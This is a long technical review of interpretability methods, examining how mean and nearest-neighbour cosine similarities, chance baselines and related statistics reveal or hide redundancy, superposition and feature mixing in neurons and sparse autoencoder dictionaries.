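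Random vectors in m dimensions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m. The trend fits the toy model, but it would look the same if the unembedding vectors were random, so it isn't evidence that language models pack tokens in an orderly way. A stronger test would compare the variance of the absolute cosines with the value expected for random vectors, as the paper did for the toy networks.

The mean squared cosine in an individual model can also be far from the chance value. The unembedding vectors with a shared offset, described earlier, have an average cosine of at least 0.27, so their mean squared cosine is at least 0.07. Random vectors would have a value that high only in about 14 dimensions or fewer.

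### Why sparse autoencoders mix features

In the toy model, the network learns the directions during training, while other experiments fix the directions in advance and test whether an SAE can find them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used this second design to study L0, the average number of active latents. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between simpler explanations (lower L0) and more accurate reconstructions (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that the mean absolute cosine between decoder directions can help to find it.

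The smallest experiment had five orthogonal features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each contained some of the correlated feature, even though training started from the correct answer. They contained a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative, and none when there was no correlation.

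The main experiment had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and a true L0 of 11. SAEs with 50 latents recovered the features when the SAE's L0 was also 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. At 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were still correct.

Low-L0 SAEs mix features because mixing reduces their reconstruction error. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features are active on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. Active features always have strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it is alone. When both are active, it misses feature 2 completely, so the squared error is 1 on those inputs and 0.4 on average over all inputs.

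Tilting the first latent so that it points along 0.6 times feature 1 plus 0.4 times feature 2 raises the error when feature 1 is active alone from 0 to 0.31, but lowers the error when both features are active from 1 to 0.08. The average error falls to 0.15, less than half its previous value. The tilt also raises the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions from 0 to 0.55.

The same thing happened with 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 correct directions, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

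Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so ordinary training moves away from it. Their proof covers SAEs without biases and predicts mixing between any two features that are sometimes active together, whether or not they are correlated. The trained SAEs, however, mixed only correlated features, probably because a bias can supply an uncorrelated feature's average contribution, so mixing would not reduce the error further.

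The damage from a low L0 can last. When L0 started at 2 and gradually rose to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end. Starting at 20 and lowering L0 to 11 produced the correct features.

### Mean decoder cosine as a test for mixing

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|,

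where h is the number of latents, dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the sum runs over all pairs. This is the mean absolute cosine. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11 and rose on both sides, over five training runs per setting.

Their explanation is a short calculation. Suppose latent i should point along feature fᵢ but also contains a share γᵢ (gamma) of a common feature g, so that

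dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g.

If all the features are orthogonal, the cosine between latents i and j is γᵢγⱼ. When every latent has γ = 0.3, every cosine is 0.09. When half have 0.3 and half have −0.3, about half the cosines are 0.09 and the rest are −0.09, so the signed mean is almost zero, but the mean absolute cosine is still 0.09. Correlations of both signs are common in language, so the signed mean could miss most of the mixing.

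This experiment is the best experimental support for Kong and colleagues' use of a low mean cosine as a sign of less polysemanticity, although they averaged signed cosines over neurons and the experiment averaged absolute cosines over SAE latents. It does not support using the mean cosine to measure redundancy. At an L0 of 5, the latents overlap because each one combines several features, and merging them would mix the features further.

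A low c_dec doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary either. For two orthogonal features f₁ and f₂, the directions (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 are also orthogonal, so c_dec is 0 although both latents mix the two features equally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results include a milder case, in which the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features. There, c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Even at this best setting, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

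When the true features overlapped slightly, with 50 features in 40 dimensions, c_dec was still roughly lowest at the true L0.

### The same test on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so they used sparse probing as an independent check. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a known property of the text, and a sparse probe may use only a few latents. If single latents match meaningful properties, sparse probes should do well. The benchmark had more than 100 probing tasks.

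In Llama's seventh layer, the curve of c_dec against L0 had a clear minimum, as in the toy experiment. In Gemma's fifth layer, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. In both models the curve had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just before the sharp rise, and probing worked best near that point. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

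The agreement with probing is encouraging, but the rule for choosing L0 changed between the experiments. In the toy data, the correct L0 was at the minimum of c_dec, while for Gemma's fifth layer the elbow matches the best probing. An elbow is harder to locate objectively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some minima are broad and that the match with probing is imperfect, particularly at high L0. They recommend c_dec as one signal among several, mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low. They think it is most useful where no probing tasks exist, for instance in SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry.

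They don't compare c_dec with its chance value. Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, so random directions would have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.017. The values plotted for its twelfth layer run from roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so even the best SAEs there are somewhat above chance, and the worst are at more than twice chance. Random directions would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.02 in about 1,600 dimensions and 0.04 in about 400.

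A mean cosine similarity above the chance level of 0.017 may have a cause other than feature mixing. Trained models use some directions more than others, so even a perfect dictionary might have a mean above chance. Comparing SAEs with different L0 on the same layer is safer, because the activations are the same and only the dictionary changes.

An average over all pairs can also hide opposite changes in different latents. For SAEs on Gemma's twelfth layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the dot products between decoder directions and the model's activations. Raising L0 from 200 to 750 made most of these values cluster more tightly around zero, which suggests less mixing, but also produced a hump of large values. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

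### A larger set of synthetic features

A language model probably has far more than fifty features, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once, and some are active much more often than others. Many form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

The benchmark measures overlap by taking each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averaging over all features. It starts from random directions and adjusts them for 100 steps to reduce the sum of squared cosines. The resulting overlap is about 0.15. Random directions alone would give about the same value, so the adjustment makes little difference at this size. The paper's approximation, √(ln N/D) for N features in D dimensions, gives only 0.11, while the nearest-neighbour formula used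 earlier, with a 2 inside the square root, gives 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would overlap about as much as the benchmark's features do.

Because the true features are known, these experiments can measure duplication directly. Each latent is matched to the true feature with which it has the largest absolute cosine. The uniqueness score is the number of different features matched, divided by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents had only 3,072 different best matches, the score would be 0.75. A second score is the average absolute cosine when latents and features are paired one to one. Both scores compare latents with the true features rather than with one another, so they can't be computed for a real model, where the true features are unknown.

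To test the effect of overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. By the chance calculation, this lowers the average largest cosine from about 0.25 to 0.1. More overlap made reconstruction worse for most types of SAE, but improved it for the matching pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. However, the matching pursuit SAE's match with the true features got worse as overlap increased. They conclude that its more flexible encoder was exploiting accidental overlaps between unrelated features.

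A poor dictionary can therefore reconstruct well even when L0 is not the problem. However, the benchmark's standard scores don't include the mean cosine between latents, so these results don't show whether c_dec would have revealed the poor dictionary.

### Related features and duplicates

Every feature in these experiments was a separate property of the data, with no duplicates, so high cosines arose because dimensions were scarce or because an SAE mixed features. The experiments are good evidence about those two causes, but they don't test how well a mean cosine detects real redundancy.

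These experiments also assume that features normally have unrelated directions. The true features were exactly orthogonal in the main experiment on L0 and close to randomly placed in the benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* does not model more complex geometry, and it acknowledges uncertainty about how much overlap, correlation or hierarchy would be realistic. In a language model, related features may have similar directions.

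Similar true features would undermine the argument for c_dec. In the calculation with a common feature g, an SAE that wrongly mixed 0.3g into every latent had cosines of 0.09. Now suppose the true features share g because they all concern one topic, so that each is √(1 − 0.09) uᵢ + 0.3g, where the directions uᵢ are orthogonal to one another and to g. A perfect SAE would learn these directions, and its cosines would also be 0.09. The two dictionaries contain the same vectors, although only the second is correct, so no statistic calculated from the decoder directions could distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require outside evidence, such as probing.

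When a network is in superposition, the similarity of its neurons also depends on how it packs its features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, simulated pairs of networks that compress the same features in different random ways. They proved that linear CKA, the similarity score mentioned earlier, is approximately m/n for such pairs when there are many more features (n) than neurons (m). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, two networks with identical features would score about 0.1. In some simulations, networks that shared only some of their features scored higher than more compressed networks that shared all of them.

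The reasoning of Liu and colleagues also applies to neurons within one network. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of them, the correlation between two neurons is the cosine similarity of their feature weights. Suppose two neurons represent three features. If the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, the neurons' weights are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and their correlation is 0. If the same features instead have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the weights are (1, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1, 0.71), and the correlation is 0.33.

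## Measurements on the neurons of trained networks

Few of the studies that measured similarity between the neurons of trained networks included a baseline, although we can sometimes supply one afterwards.

### Clusters of similar weights

In *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada counted the redundant neurons in a layer by clustering the layer's neurons according to their incoming weight vectors. They started with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two most similar clusters while the average cosine similarity between the two clusters' members was above a threshold τ. They counted one neuron per cluster as distinct and the rest as redundant, so a layer whose 100 neurons form 80 clusters has 20 redundant neurons.

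They first applied this to networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, no pair had a cosine above 0.4, but with four such layers, many pairs reached about 0.9. The number of redundant neurons also grew almost linearly with the width of the layers, though growth in proportion to width means only that redundant neurons make up a constant share of the layer.

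ReLU networks had fewer redundant neurons than networks using the sigmoid, which maps each neuron's total input to a value between 0 and 1. The choice of random starting weights made little difference in shallow networks. In deep sigmoid networks, He initialisation, which scales the starting weights according to the number of inputs, led to the least redundancy.

The measurements had no chance baseline, but random directions can't explain the results for the deep MNIST networks. With random weight vectors, fewer than one in ten layers of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each would contain even one pair with a cosine similarity above 0.4. Chance produces more such pairs when the weight vectors are short. If 64 neurons each read a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, their weight vectors have only 27 numbers, and about 35 of the 2,016 pairs would exceed 0.4 by chance.

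A shared offset could also inflate the count. Suppose every pair among 1,000 neurons has a cosine of exactly 0.5. Their weight vectors are linearly independent, yet with τ = 0.4 the procedure merges them all and counts 999 as redundant. With τ = 0.6 it counts none. It therefore helps to see how the count changes with the threshold, as Ayinde and colleagues reported for VGG image classifiers trained on small photographs.

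| Network | Convolutional layers | Redundant at τ = 0.4 | Redundant at τ = 0.7 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 8 | 34.0% | 12.8% | 92.09% |
| VGG-13 | 10 | 37.8% | 12.9% | 93.65% |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 58.8% | 37.2% | 93.51% |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 72.4% | 60.3% | 93.24% |

In VGG-19, the share of redundant neurons hardly changes with the threshold, which suggests that the clusters are tight. In VGG-11, most of the clusters found at a threshold of 0.4 are loose.

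Ayinde and colleagues thought the table might indicate a strong link between redundancy and poor performance on new data. I put little weight on that because the least redundant network was also the least accurate. From VGG-13 to VGG-19, the redundant share at τ = 0.7 rose from 13 to 60 per cent, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

Neurons in a layer tend to form groups with similar outputs during training, which is called condensation. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) followed 200 ReLU neurons in a two-layer network. The network fitted its training data quickly, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. Much later, after the neurons' strengths had nearly stabilised, two groups each converged on a common direction, and the largest angle within each group shrank roughly exponentially. The error on new data also fell late, so growing similarity need not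 accompany worse generalisation. The mean signed cosine would not show this change if two equal groups condensed in opposite directions, because the positive cosines within groups would cancel the negative ones between them.

### Neurons with similar meanings

Dreyer and colleagues used the average nearest-neighbour cosine described earlier to compare what neurons appear to respond to. To do this, they represented each neuron's most activating images with DINOv2, a vision model. They also checked that the cosines match human judgement. People asked to pick the odd one out of three sets of images, two of which came from the same neuron, were right 85.6 per cent of the time, while choosing by cosine was right more than 97 per cent of the time.

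Among well-known image classifiers, larger and wider ones such as ResNet101 scored as more redundant. To see how training affects redundancy, Dreyer and colleagues trained four smaller classifiers with two modifications, dropout and a sparsity penalty. Dropout switches off a random 40 per cent of the neurons at each training step, which should encourage duplicate neurons. The sparsity penalty discourages strong activations.

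| Network | Unmodified | With dropout | With sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| VGG-13 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Dropout slightly raised redundancy in the VGG networks and had no clear effect on the others. The sparsity penalty greatly lowered redundancy in three networks and slightly raised it in the fourth.

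Without a baseline, it's hard to tell whether 0.84 is high, because averaging images magnifies whatever they have in common. Suppose any two unrelated images have a cosine of 0.1. The averages of two separate sets of 50 unrelated images then have a cosine of about 0.1/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 0.85. In that case, neurons that responded to images at random would look about as redundant as ResNet34's.

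Real neurons are more selective than that. Two images from the same ResNet34 neuron had an average cosine of 0.45, and using this in place of the second 0.1 in the formula lowers the result for unrelated neurons to 0.22. On that assumption, ResNet34's score is well above chance. But the baseline depends on how alike each neuron's own images are, and the sparsity penalty also raised that similarity, from 0.45 to 0.60. By the same formula, that change alone would have reduced ResNet34's score from 0.84 to about 0.64. So roughly half of the drop occurred because each neuron's images became more alike, and the rest because they became less like those of its nearest neighbour.

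Dreyer and colleagues also found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs in a ResNet50. The photographs it had learned to classify include more than a hundred dog breeds, so the network may need many of these neurons to tell the breeds apart. This illustrates their warning that neurons with similar meanings can have different functions.

### Five hidden channels

Researchers have often taken a low average similarity between neurons as evidence of specialisation. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) averaged the Pearson correlations between neurons' responses to different classes of image, and interpreted lower averages in higher layers as a sign of growing specialisation. Guichard and Nichele drew a similar conclusion from far fewer units.

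Their grid of cells classifies handwritten digits. Each cell has one channel for the image, ten for the classification and five hidden channels. They took the near-zero average cosine similarity described earlier to mean that the five hidden channels are orthogonal, with no redundancy left.

There are other reasons to think the channels do different things. The network has only about 9,800 parameters, so it has little spare capacity. In pictures of the hidden channels, one appears to mark edges and another where strokes cross. Hidden channels from a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 also helped a second network learn all ten digits from a few examples. This is decent evidence that the channels hold useful and varied information, but it doesn't show that all five are distinct.

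The average cosine also can't show how many distinct patterns the channels contain. Suppose channels 11 and 12 are identical, and channels 13 and 14 are identical and orthogonal to the first two. Channel 15 is the opposite of channel 13. Two of the ten cosines are 1, two are −1 and six are 0, so their average is 0. But the five channels contain only two patterns, because the update rule can use a negative weight to turn a pattern into its opposite.

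Guichard and Nichele describe the channels' roles as "synergistic or inhibitory". If they mean that some pairs of channels have positive cosines and others negative ones, those pairs aren't orthogonal, and the average is near zero because the positive and negative values cancel.

With only ten pairs, an average near zero is also likely by chance. The cosines between five random directions in four dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average of the ten cosines has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√10, or about 0.16.

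The ten separate cosines would be much more informative than their average. If all of them lie strictly between −0.25 and 0.25, the five vectors are linearly independent. This range can't be widened, because five vectors whose cosines are all −0.25 point to the corners of a regular simplex and are linearly dependent. Guichard and Nichele plot each pair's cosine over time, but they base their conclusion on the average.

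The average over images should use the absolute values of the cosines, because a pair with a cosine of 0.8 for half the digits and −0.8 for the other half would otherwise appear orthogonal. Comparing channels taken from different images would give a suitable baseline, because it preserves the smoothness of each channel's pattern, which makes large cosines more likely by chance. Only a removal test can show whether the network could do without a channel.

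### An index with a built-in baseline

Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, tried to build the baseline into the measure. They add a layer that replaces each hidden activation with a weighted sum of all of them, and they call the matrix of weights the coupling matrix. If the units are independent, the off-diagonal entries should look like random noise, so their index measures how far the distribution of those entries is from a normal distribution.

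In the theoretical version, the entries are correlations measured over N inputs. A standard formula, z = √(N − 3) × artanh(r), converts each correlation r into a value z. If the true correlation is zero, z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.02 gives a z of about 2. The index is the energy distance between the z values and this normal distribution:

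2 × E|Z − G| − E|Z − Z′| − E|G − G′|.

Here E is the average, Z and Z′ are random draws from the z values, and G and G′ are random draws from the normal distribution. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. This design is sensible because even a small shared correlation would shift the z values and raise the index.

Before the comparison, the published algorithm subtracts the median of the entries and divides by a measure of their spread. This removes the effect of the mean and the spread, leaving only the shape of the distribution. If every correlation were close to 0.5 with normally distributed scatter, the index would be zero. Many of the reported scores are near 0.01, which fits the rescaled version better. Without the rescaling, a score of 0.01 over 10,000 inputs would require correlations with a spread of only about 0.012, barely above the 0.010 expected by chance.

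The index would also miss duplicates. In the earlier example of 900 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, duplicating 100 of them would raise the index by only about 0.000002 if we applied it to the cosines.

Yavuz and Yanikoglu nevertheless found that the index predicts performance in simple networks. On the digit datasets and a set of clothing pictures, nearly all accurate networks with one hidden layer scored below 0.01, and networks above 0.012 did badly. This threshold didn't hold for larger networks. In networks with two hidden layers trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object, very wide first layers often scored 1.0 to 1.2. The most accurate of these networks had wide layers and a raised score in the first layer. Yavuz and Yanikoglu suggest that some redundancy may help by filtering out noise.

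They also found that the estimate is unreliable for small layers and recommend at least 96 units, so it could not answer the question about Guichard and Nichele's five channels.

### Similar neurons in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* has a better baseline, although Gurnee and colleagues designed it to test whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. They compared five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random weights. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, they found the highest Pearson correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens of text. They then replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of that layer's neurons, and found the highest correlation again. A neuron's excess correlation is the first maximum minus the second, averaged over the four models.

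Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3 per cent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later used the same cut-off to follow neurons in five GPT-2 Small models through training.

The random mixtures preserve the information in a layer but not its individual neurons. Shuffling would have been a much weaker test, because shuffled neurons have correlations of around 0.0001 over 100 million tokens, and almost any real relationship would exceed that.

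The mixtures have a weakness too, because a sum of thousands of neurons has a roughly normal distribution and can't closely match a neuron that is usually silent and occasionally very active. Most of the universal neurons were of this kind, so their baseline was low. With that caveat, the same design could test for redundancy inside one network by comparing each neuron's highest correlation with another neuron in its layer against its highest correlation with random mixtures of the others.

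Within a single model, Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent copies but few literal duplicates. They checked for duplicates by calculating the cosine between each neuron and its nearest neighbour, separately for incoming and outgoing weights. Universal neurons had closer neighbours than other neurons did.

They considered several explanations for the near-copies. One was weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which can favour spreading a function over several neurons. If a neuron has incoming weights of length a and outgoing weights of length b, its penalty is a² + b². Two copies, each with outgoing weights half as large, have the same combined effect and a total penalty of 2a² + b²/2, which is lower only if b is more than about 1.4 times a.

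Gurnee and colleagues thought the scarcity of literal duplicates favoured two other explanations. The neurons may agree on common inputs but respond to different rare ones, or they may detect the same thing with different errors, so that combining them improves accuracy. If two neurons are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them halves the variance of the error. In both cases the neurons have similar activation profiles, but removing one would still make the network worse.

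They also found a pair of neurons with nearly opposite outgoing weights, at a cosine of −0.886. Raising the activation of one made the model's next-word predictions less certain, and raising the other made them more certain. Neither a signed average nor a measure that ignores sign shows that two neurons change the same quantity in opposite directions.

### Weak correlations in living neurons

Neuroscientists have met a related problem in animal recordings, where most pairs of neurons are only weakly correlated. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 cells in a salamander retina while showing it films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each.

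Ninety per cent of the correlations were weak, between −0.02 and 0.1, yet ten of the cells fired in the same window several times a minute. If the cells had been independent, this would have happened about once every three weeks. When Schneidman and colleagues shuffled each cell's activity in time, the excess joint firing disappeared.

Part of the explanation is that a correlation of 0.1 is not small for cells that rarely fire. If two cells each fire in 2 per cent of windows, they would fire together in 0.04 per cent of windows if they fired independently. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 0.24 per cent, about six times as much. The same arithmetic applies to artificial units that are active on few inputs.

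Small correlations also add up across a population. If n units have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total activity is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With ρ = 0.04, the variance is about 2.6 times as large for 40 units and 41 times as large for 1,000.

Schneidman and colleagues then tested whether the pairwise correlations were enough to explain the group behaviour. For groups of ten cells, they built the least structured model that reproduces each cell's firing rate and every pairwise correlation. It captured about 90 per cent of the total dependence among the cells, but this required all 45 correlations and the ten firing rates, and the average correlation would not have been enough.

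In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) found that the state of a single neuron can be predicted well from the rest of the population, which they point out could allow errors to be corrected. The neurons are therefore redundant in the sense that they share information, even though most pairs look nearly unrelated. An artificial layer may behave differently, but the test is easy to repeat by counting how often many units are active together, before and after shuffling each unit's activations.

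In some recordings, the spread of the correlations is more informative than their mean. *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* (2019) studied the motor cortex of macaques, where correlations are weak on average but vary widely between pairs of neurons. In its model, the mean is low because inhibition damps the fluctuations that all the neurons share, and the spread is large because many other patterns of joint activity are close to instability. These patterns don't show up in the population's average activity, but the width of the distribution of correlations indicates how close the network is to instability.

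## Measurements on the features found by sparse autoencoders

Duplicates barely affect the mean cosine over all pairs, especially in an SAE, which has far more pairs than most layers of neurons. If each of 32,768 latents had one duplicate and was unrelated to all the others, only 16,384 of about 537 million pairs would have a cosine of 1. Those pairs would raise the mean by 0.00003, even though half of the dictionary would be redundant.

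Researchers looking for repeated latents therefore tend to report nearest neighbours or count the pairs above a threshold. The mean over all pairs is better suited to finding a fault that affects most latents slightly, such as the feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso detected with the mean absolute decoder cosine. It is unlikely to reveal a few close pairs. In 105 SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on artificial data, only 81 of 18.6 million pairs of active latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more.

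### Matching latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary contains new features or only finer versions of the features in a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and used nearest neighbours to compare their dictionaries.

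Many latents in the larger SAE, which has 1,536, had a decoder cosine close to 1 with at least one of the 768 latents in the smaller SAE. In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both latents fired strongly on the same text and promoted similar next words. But the distribution of each latent's highest cosine also had a long tail of lower values, and 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3 with it.

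Random directions would give a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.13 here, so 0.3 is well above chance. Even so, the smaller SAE seems to have lacked the feature. Its reconstruction error was 0.59 higher when the "make sure" latent was active than when it was inactive, compared with an increase of only 0.29 for the larger SAE.

Leask and colleagues chose decoder cosines partly because activation profiles take more computing time to compare. They checked the two measures against each other for latents in these two SAEs and found close agreement where the decoder cosine was above 0.5, with an R² of 0.87. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so 1 would be perfect agreement.) This agreement had to be measured because Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder and activation similarity can be completely independent.

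I don't expect such close agreement between latents of the same SAE. Two separately trained SAEs may each learn a latent for the same common feature, and those two latents will share a direction and a firing pattern. Within one SAE, a second latent with the same direction and firing pattern is usually useless, so the pairs with similar directions that remain after training are more likely to fire on different inputs.

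### What a cosine of 0.7 means for reconstruction

Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent's maximum cosine predicts its effect on reconstruction error. They inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, one at a time. Latents with a maximum cosine below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Those above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice.

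A simple calculation gives almost the same cut-off. Suppose the activations contain a feature of strength 1 along the new latent's direction, and the smaller SAE has one latent at a cosine of c to it. This latent reconstructs the feature best by firing with strength c, which leaves a squared error of 1 − c². If we add the new latent at strength 1, it reconstructs the feature perfectly by itself, so the old latent's contribution becomes the error, and the squared error is c². Adding the new latent therefore reduces the error only if c² is less than 1 − c², or c is less than 0.707.

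For two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, the cut-off was 0.4. One possible reason is that several latents in the smaller SAE each capture part of the feature, and their contributions add up. Three orthogonal latents, each at a cosine of 0.4 to the new latent, together capture 3 × 0.16, or 48 per cent, of its squared length, while a single latent at 0.7 captures 49 per cent. A threshold that works for one model's SAEs may therefore be wrong for another's, and the nearest neighbour alone can understate how much of a latent's direction the rest of a dictionary already covers.

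### Nearest neighbours within a dictionary

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for close neighbours for a different reason. Some features may be curved. The days of the week, for example, may lie around a circle. They trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the SAEs could keep lowering their training loss by "tiling" the circle, with each latent covering a shorter arc. If latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 with 8 latents and 0.97 with 24. The 24 latents have a signed mean cosine of −0.04 and an effective dimension of 2.

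Tiling could waste much of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature could take up many latents through tiling, while every other feature needed one. In that simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only about 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of latents tiling a curved feature in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Nearest-neighbour cosines were well above the roughly 0.1 expected for random directions, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had a small group of 10 to 100 latents with a nearest neighbour above 0.97. In the one SAE where they examined this group, every nearest neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens of text. These pairs can't be tiling a feature, because only one latent in each is in use. Many of the active latents fired on single digits or letters.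 Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a curved feature during training and then lost some of the latents, but they have no firm explanation.

Dead latents can inflate a count of similar pairs. When Zhang and Wang removed the pairs with a dead latent from the least active quarter of each dictionary, the total number of similar pairs fell by less than 1 per cent in one type of SAE and by more than half in another. They suggest that dead latents stay close to their random starting directions and match one another by chance. Chance can't be the whole explanation if the starting directions were independent. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so even billions of random pairs would not produce one. Either initialisation or training must have made these directions similar.

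Michaud and colleagues found a larger share of very close neighbours in an SAE with 7,680 latents for Inception-v1, an image classifier. These may be duplicates. The training penalised the sum of the latents' activations, so two copies that each fire with strength 2 incur the same penalty as one latent that fires with strength 4. A penalty on the number of active latents would be lower for the single latent. Checking whether the neighbours fire together would show whether they are copies or tiles, but the study reports only their cosines.

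Some evidence also suggests that tiling is uncommon. On the circle, every point was the same distance from the centre, whereas real features usually vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs probably used one latent for each of the two opposite directions along an axis, an arrangement with no high positive cosines.

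### Opposite pairs among frequently active latents

SAEs trained on language models contain many such opposite pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined dense latents, which it defines as those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. For each pair of latents, it multiplies the cosine between their encoder vectors by the cosine between their decoder vectors. If both cosines are −0.95, the product is 0.90. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens. Two almost identical latents would also score highly, but scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. The pattern appeared in SAEs for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and in two types of SAE.

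As in the toy model of superposition, a signed mean hides these pairs because any other latent's cosines with the two members cancel. The signed nearest-neighbour cosine and a count of cosines above 0.7 also miss the pairs.

Whether to call an opposite pair redundant depends on the purpose. The two latents lie on the same axis, but deleting either would lose information, for the same reason as with opposite ReLU neurons. In one pair from Gemma-2-2b, the first latent fired on the parts of a text that gave facts about a casino, and its opposite fired on the parts about looking for a buyer.

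The axes also seem to be a real property of the language model. In the study, a new SAE trained on activations with the directions of the dense latents removed had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

### Similar latents among the most dominant

Zhang and Wang conducted the largest survey of similar decoder directions, covering more than 600 SAEs of seven types, trained mostly on small language models. They suspected that an average over all latents would be misleading because a few latents contribute a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input.

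They measured this with a latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. If only three latents fire, with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6. They divided each dictionary into quarters by dominance averaged over inputs, removed latents that never fired, and counted two latents as linked if the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors was at least 0.7.

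The most dominant quarter had more than its share of these links. For each SAE, Zhang and Wang divided the quarter's share of link ends by its share of active latents. The median ratio over all the SAEs was 1.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.51 to 1.74. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5 per cent of the SAEs, and the concentration also appeared at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

A shared offset is an unlikely cause because the decoder directions were nearly perpendicular to the average activation, with median angles of 90 to 94 degrees.

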